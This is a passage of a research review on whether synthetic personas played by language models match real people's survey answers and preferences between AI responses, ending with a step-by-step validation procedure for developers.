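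The share was above 70% in all four of their large datasets, which cover political opinions, hate speech, chatbot safety and moral judgments. Profiles also predicted ratings better than demographics did, except for political opinions, where party and ideology are informative. The results may differ from SynthesizeMe's because of the task, since someone's view of hate speech is probably easier to describe in a sentence than their taste in chatbot answers.

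Summaries lose information, but people can read them. A user could correct a line such as "prefers blunt advice", but couldn't correct a list of numbers inside a reward model. The model writing the summary may invent a reason for a choice. For example, someone who chose a secular answer about grief may only have liked its length. To address this, *EpiPersona* (2026) instructs the model to return nothing if a choice doesn't imply a lasting preference.

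Researchers can also simulate users without any description. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo et al., 2024) found that prompting language models with personas gave preferences that were too uniform compared with real people's, so it built its simulated users from a set of existing reward models instead. These users disagree more, but they don't correspond to anyone in particular.

### What each design can validate

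| Source of the profile | What a developer can check | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Whether a model adapts to a description | Whether such people exist, and how many |
| Population statistics | Whether the personas match the population's demographics | What any of them prefer |
| Survey answers | Whether the comparisons follow the respondent's stated values | Whether the respondent would choose the same answer |
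| Past choices | Whether the profile predicts choices it was not built from | The person's reasons, and tastes they had no chance to show |

A person might want a blunt answer when panicking about a presentation. An invented population would include this person only if a language model had generated them. A census record contains nothing about tone, so GPT-4 would have to guess the preference from age or occupation, and might assign a preference for bluntness to every retired manager. The values survey doesn't cover tone either, and though it might record that the person values self-reliance, that is compatible with wanting a warm answer or a blunt one. Only past choices could reveal the preference directly, provided that some of the earlier comparisons offered both kinds of answer.

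## Checking whether synthetic personas match real people

Checking whether personas resemble the people they stand for requires comparing their answers with those people's answers. The comparison can test whether personas match a population's average answer, the spread of its answers, the answers of each subgroup, the links between a person's answers to different questions, or the choices of one named individual. Some of these are much harder to match than others.

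### Five tests, from easy to hard

Suppose four people rate how much they like warm answers and how much they like detailed ones, each from 1 to 5. Four sets of personas imitate them. Each cell gives the warmth score, then the detail score.

| | Ana (older) | Ben (older) | Carla (younger) | Dev (younger) | First test failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 5, 5 | 3, 1 | 3, 5 | 1, 1 | |
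| Set 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | Spread |
| Set 2 | 3, 5 | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 3, 1 | Subgroups |
| Set 3 | 5, 1 | 3, 5 | 3, 1 | 1, 5 | Links between answers |
| Set 4 | 3, 1 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 | 3, 5 | Individuals |

Set 1 matches both averages but removes all disagreement. Set 2 restores the disagreement but gives older people an average warmth score of 2 instead of 4. Set 3 matches the scores within each age group but wrongly shows that people who like warmth more tend to like detail less. Set 4 passes all of these tests, but its scores are wrong for every individual.

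Personas that matched every individual's preferences would pass all five tests, but matching most individuals isn't enough. If 60 out of 100 people prefer the warm answer when the speaker is panicking, personas that always choose the warm answer match those 60 people but never express the preference of the other 40.

Most tests that compare synthetic personas with real people use survey questions about values and politics, because large surveys have already collected people's answers. Far fewer test whether personas can predict which of two AI responses a person would prefer.

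### A country's typical answer

Telling a model which country to represent usually brings its answers closer to that country's, but how much closer depends on the wording. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 101 World Values Survey questions, for 13 combinations of language and country. One prompt stated that the user came from the country, another told the model to answer as if it came from there, and a third asked how someone from there would answer. The table shows how much closer each prompt moved the answers to the survey responses, where the largest possible distance is 1.

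| Model | User from the country | Persona from the country | Forecast of a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

For three of the four models, asking the model to forecast responses worked better than asking it to play a role. Even GPT-5.4's forecasts were 0.27 away from the survey responses, but part of that distance is unavoidable because each model gave only one answer per question and country. Any single answer is at least 0.4 away from a population that splits 60 to 40. The test can therefore measure whether a model finds the centre of national opinion, but not whether it reproduces disagreement.

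The models did best on religion and on countries such as Jordan and Egypt, whose values differ clearly from the models' defaults. They did badly on trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated India's trust and failed to capture China's. The gains were also small for Britain, Canada and the US, and Qwen's forecasts for these countries were further from the survey than its answers when no country was specified. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models handle large, familiar contrasts better than fine distinctions. A developer who validated personas on Egyptian views of religion would therefore have little reason to trust them on Canadian views of courts.

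### The spread of opinion and its subgroups

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gave four models the demographics of real survey respondents. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The study used 10 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries.

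The models reproduced the overall spread of American answers well when the prompt asked for the probability of each answer. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, they scored between 0.01 and 0.02, compared with 0.06 to 0.09 when the prompt asked for a single answer. However, when asked for probabilities, the smaller Llama model gave unusable replies on the world survey 85% of the time.

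The good overall spread of the models' answers hid large errors about subgroups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but they explained up to 67% in the models' answers. Real education groups differed by less than 5 percentage points on whether the government or individuals should provide for people, but the gap was 74 points among one model's personas. With single answers, Sonnet 4.6 picked the wrong group as the most extreme in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. A developer relying on these personas might build separate models for groups that hardly differ.

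Testing a model with and without a demographic profile can show whether the profile helps. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, had two models answer 31 questions on behalf of more than 2,300 Americans, once with up to eight demographic attributes and once with none. With the profiles, Llama-2-13B's accuracy fell from 37.0% to 36.6% and Qwen3-4B's rose from 39.1% to 39.8%. Neither change was statistically significant. Random guessing scored 27.3%.

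Taday Morocho and colleagues also report that personas significantly worsened the fit in many cases, but their subgroup results show only a few clear drops in accuracy. The largest was among people who had never had a job, for whom Llama's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 30.6%. The profiles redistributed errors more than they reduced them. Both models are small and old, so the effects may differ in size for current models.

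### Answers that belong together

A simulated population can answer each question realistically and still combine the answers in ways that real people don't. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber et al., 2026) tested this by having Phi-3 Mini, a small model, answer 193 questions from the World Values Survey 500 times for each of ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. The paper compared persona prompts with OpinionGPT, versions of the same model that other researchers had fine-tuned on Reddit posts from each group.

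On individual questions, OpinionGPT usually came closer to the real groups. The researchers then looked at pairs of questions. If groups that value family highly also respect authority, for example, the two questions have a positive correlation. They calculated this for every pair of questions with ordered answers, and measured how closely the simulated pattern of correlations matched the real one:

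| Source of the answers | Match with the real pattern |
|---|---|
| Survey data with the links between questions shuffled | 0.00 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.09 |
| Persona prompts | 0.16 |
| One random half of the survey against the other | 0.999 |

The method that was better at matching real people's answers to single questions was worse at matching the correlations between questions, and both methods were far from the real pattern. These correlations come from the average answers of ten groups, so they can't show whether one simulated person's answers are consistent with each other.

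In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 individual American adults. Their updated results use Claude Opus 5.5. The average strength of the correlation between answers to two questions was 0.12 among the real people and 0.36 among personas based on demographics, so a persona's opinion on one question predicted its other opinions better than a real person's did. In preference data, this could mean that personas who like short answers also tend to like blunt ones, leaving too few who want a short, warm reply.

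### Predicting a named person

A model's personas are worth using to simulate individuals only if they beat very simple methods. Chen, Zhu and Zheng built a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the American survey, the table matched 58.9% of people's answers, and the best model did no better. On the world survey, the table matched 38.8%, while the models matched between 17% and 25% when they gave single answers.

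The table contains thousands of real answers to the same questions, which a developer who turns to personas usually doesn't have. The result shows that personas are a poor substitute for existing data, but they may still be useful where no data exists.

Park and colleagues did considerably better. Each participant spoke with an AI interviewer for about two hours, on subjects from childhood to politics, and then completed surveys. The model received different parts of this material and predicted the person's answers to 150 General Social Survey questions. The researchers withheld the question they were testing and removed questions that overlapped heavily with the interview or with one another.

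| Basis for the prediction | Same answer as the person |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

These figures are easier to compare as a share of the possible improvement:

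share of improvement = (accuracy − simple baseline) / (repeat rate − simple baseline)

Demographics achieve 5% of the possible improvement over giving everyone the most common answer, an interview achieves 50%, and an interview combined with survey answers achieves 67%. Some researchers instead divide a model's accuracy by the repeat rate, which makes weak results look strong. Giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75% on that measure (59.3 / 79.5). *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites a ratio of this kind, a "relative accuracy of 85%" for simulations based on two-hour interviews.

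The interviews worked because they contained relevant facts about the person. They contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. The model's accuracy was still 67.1% after the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, so it needed much less than the full two hours. But the extra information didn't help predict how people divided real money in economic games, where every version did about as well as predicting the average choice.

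Other attempts to imitate individuals have had less success. In a large comparison, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* reports an average correlation of only 0.20 between people's answers and the answers of models given detailed information about those people. These models were modestly more accurate than the same kind of model given no personal information. A long profile evidently isn't enough to predict a person's answer if the profile has little to do with the question.

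People's past choices of the same kind are another useful source. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used data from Brazilians who had chosen between pairs of policies from the two main presidential candidates' programmes. Fine-tuned models predicted people's remaining choices better than a rule that left-wing and right-wing voters always pick the policies of the candidate on their side. Adding the predictions to data from a random sample of participants also improved estimates of what all the participants wanted. These results support the use of data in the same form as a preference dataset, but the party-line rule is a weak baseline, and a statistical model fitted to the same choices would be a fairer comparison.

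### Stereotypes and lost variation

Demographic personas exaggerate the differences between groups and understate the differences within them. Both errors can come from asking a model for each person's single most likely answer. Suppose 60% of liberals and 40% of conservatives trust banks, and the two groups are the same size. Politics then explains 4% of the variation in trust. A model that has learned these percentages exactly, but must give the most likely answer, will answer "trust" for every liberal and "don't trust" for every conservative. Its answers will be right 60% of the time, the highest accuracy possible from politics alone, but politics will explain 100% of the variation in them.

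If the model instead answered "trust" for a random 60% of liberals and 40% of conservatives, the spread of its answers would be correct, but its accuracy would fall to 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A developer who wants realistic variation must therefore accept lower accuracy for individuals, unless the profiles include more information about them.

This arithmetic probably explains part of the stereotyping that Chen and colleagues measured with single answers. But the models exaggerated group differences even when they gave probabilities, which suggests that they also have mistaken associations. The larger model, Sonnet 4.6, exaggerated differences more than Haiku 4.5 on both surveys.

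Park and colleagues found that demographic personas matched a simulation with no information about the person 75% of the time, but matched the actual person only 61% of the time. When the personas used interviews and survey answers, these figures became 64% and 73%. The spread of their answers also rose from 70% to 87% of the spread among real people.

Adding details to a persona can make it worse at predicting people's responses if the details don't come from a real person. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, decision style and background. Inside one Qwen model, the average distance between the representations of different personas shrank by about 60%. This doesn't necessarily mean that the personas behaved more alike, but in marketing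 tests, personas with only an age and a gender predicted people's responses with 61.8% accuracy, against 50.7% for detailed customer profiles written by experts. The interviews in Park's study had the opposite effect because they gave the model true information about the person it was imitating.

### Wording, order and choice of model

If an irrelevant change to the prompt alters a persona's answer, the answer doesn't measure a stable preference. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, about 10% of the two Claude models' answers changed on the American survey. On the world survey, 14% of Sonnet's answers and 23% of Haiku's changed. When the American questions were repeated without any changes, only 1 to 3% of the answers differed.

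A model's answers can also be consistent but wrong. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) had nine models estimate which airports, restaurants and products people would choose. Each model's answers soon stabilised when the researchers repeated a prompt, but the top choices differed between models. The answers varied more between Llama models of different sizes than they did within any one of those models when the traveller's description changed. The study has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show which model was closest, but it does show that the choice of model can determine the preferences a simulated population appears to have.

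### One model in every role

Validation becomes circular when the same model writes the answers, plays the personas and judges the result. Suppose a model associates older people with preferring blunt answers. It writes a blunt answer for an older persona, chooses that answer while playing the persona, and then judges that the choice fits. All three steps would agree even if most older people preferred warm answers. PERSONA's test has this weakness, since GPT-4 chose its own rewrites in 96% of cases.

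The same problem can affect methods tested on simulated data. In one experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues used GPT-4o to play PRISM's 1,500 participants. Another model rewrote answers to suit particular participants, and GPT-4o chose between each original and its rewrite on behalf of 50 people. These choices were used for both training and testing. The training and test sets contained different users and pairs, which prevents a method from memorising the answers, but a high score still shows only that the method has learned how GPT-4o imitates people. The researchers needed their separate test with real users to show that people liked the results.

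Using a different model as the judge removes some of the circularity, because a second model may not share the first one's errors. But two models may have learned the same stereotype from similar text, so their agreement can't replace a human answer.

Many researchers don't compare their personas with real people, which would reveal such errors. Most of the 63 persona studies that Batzner and colleagues reviewed didn't discuss in their main text how representative the personas were, though the 11% that concerned simulations or fictional characters didn't need a representative population. In 60% of the studies, the interaction was entirely artificial, unlike normal chatbot use. The studies also often didn't compare results across social groups or with established baselines.

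### Choices between AI answers

The best direct test on AI answers is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the team behind PRISM. Two years after the original study, 530 of its participants, from 52 countries, returned. Each talked to four versions of Llama at the same time, without knowing which was which, and then ranked them. The four were the ordinary model, a version trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, a version with that training that was also adjusted for the individual, and a version given a description of the participant in its prompt.

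GPT-4o then played each participant, using the person's demographics, values and written wishes for how AI should behave. In one version, it read the person's actual conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking them.

Across the population, the simulated strength of preference for each model closely matched people's actual strength of preference, with a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99. But the comparison covered only four models, and people clearly preferred the two trained on PRISM ratings. When GPT-4o was given the real conversations, it ranked those two in the wrong order, although people only slightly preferred one to the other.

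The simulation was much less accurate about individuals:

| Method of guessing a person's favourite model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% |
| Always naming the most popular model | About 33% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o after reading the person's conversations | 40.1% |
| The person's own scores from the same session | 68.8% |

The 33% figure is calculated from the odds that Kirk and colleagues report for each model coming first. GPT-4o therefore did no better with its own conversations than someone who knew only which model was most popular. It did better when it read the real conversations, but the profile may have contributed little. Both people and simulated raters favoured longer and more specific answers, so GPT-4o could have beaten chance by recognising qualities that most people like. A run without profiles would settle this, but every simulated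 rater had one.

The human figure compares two judgments that people made minutes apart, so it is probably higher than it would be if they were retested after two weeks.

The profiles may partly explain the poor predictions. *Drift* (2025) points out that PRISM participants' descriptions of themselves may not match the preferences they followed when rating answers. Consistent with this, *SynthesizeMe!* found that past choices helped Llama 3.3 70B predict new ones, while demographics and written personas did not. The evidence so far suggests that personas can help predict widely shared tastes in AI answers but are little help in predicting who departs from them. A newer model than GPT-4o, given better information about each person, might do better.

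### A validation procedure

A developer can check a set of personas before relying on them as follows.

1. **State the use and the reference population.** Screening ten versions of a model requires accurate averages. Deciding whether older users need a different default requires accurate subgroups. Personalization requires accurate individuals.
2. **Collect judgments from real raters and hold them out.** The raters should come from the reference population and compare the kinds of answers that the personas will compare. Nobody should use these judgments to build the personas or adjust their prompts. New answers are safer than public survey questions, which may be in a model's training data. With one judgment per person, 100 people in a subgroup give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and 400 give about 5.
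3. **Run the model without personas.** The developer should also give each persona another person's profile and test a rule that always picks the most popular answer. If the shuffled profiles work as well as the correct ones, the model isn't using anything specific to the person.
4. **Ask the same people again.** If the model alone predicts 62% of choices, personas raise this to 64%, and people repeat 76% of their choices two weeks later, the personas supply only 2 of the 14 points between the model and the repeat rate.
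5. **Report errors for each subgroup.** This should include the differences between groups, because personas can exaggerate a gap even when the total looks right. To test the spread, the developer should ask for probabilities or draw many answers instead of taking one most likely answer.
6. **Change what shouldn't matter.** If reversing the answers, rewording the profile or switching to another model changes the conclusion, the personas don't support it.

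The repeat rate is a useful benchmark but not a strict limit. People who repeat only 68% of their choices may still state their lasting preferences correctly 80% of the time, so a perfect model of those preferences would match 80% of their recorded choices.

| What the personas match in held-out human data | What the developer could use them for |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the model without personas | Testing software and finding unclear instructions |
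| The average for the population | Discarding clearly worse models before a human test |
| The spread within each subgroup | Estimating how divided people are and where to collect more ratings |
| The links between answers | Exploring which combinations of tastes a product should serve |
| Individuals' choices, nearly as well as they repeat them | Suggesting personal settings that users can correct |

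Each result applies only to the population, prompt type and model tested. A developer who updates the model behind the personas has to repeat at least part of the check.

Personas that don't quite match real people can still be useful alongside human ratings. Suppose the personas prefer the warm answer in 70% of a large set of comparisons. On a random part of that set that people also rated, the personas prefer it 72% of the time and people 60%. The developer can subtract this 12-point error from 70% and estimate that people would prefer the warm answer in 58% of the full set. To estimate what a subgroup prefers, the developer has to calculate the correction from ratings by that subgroup's own members.
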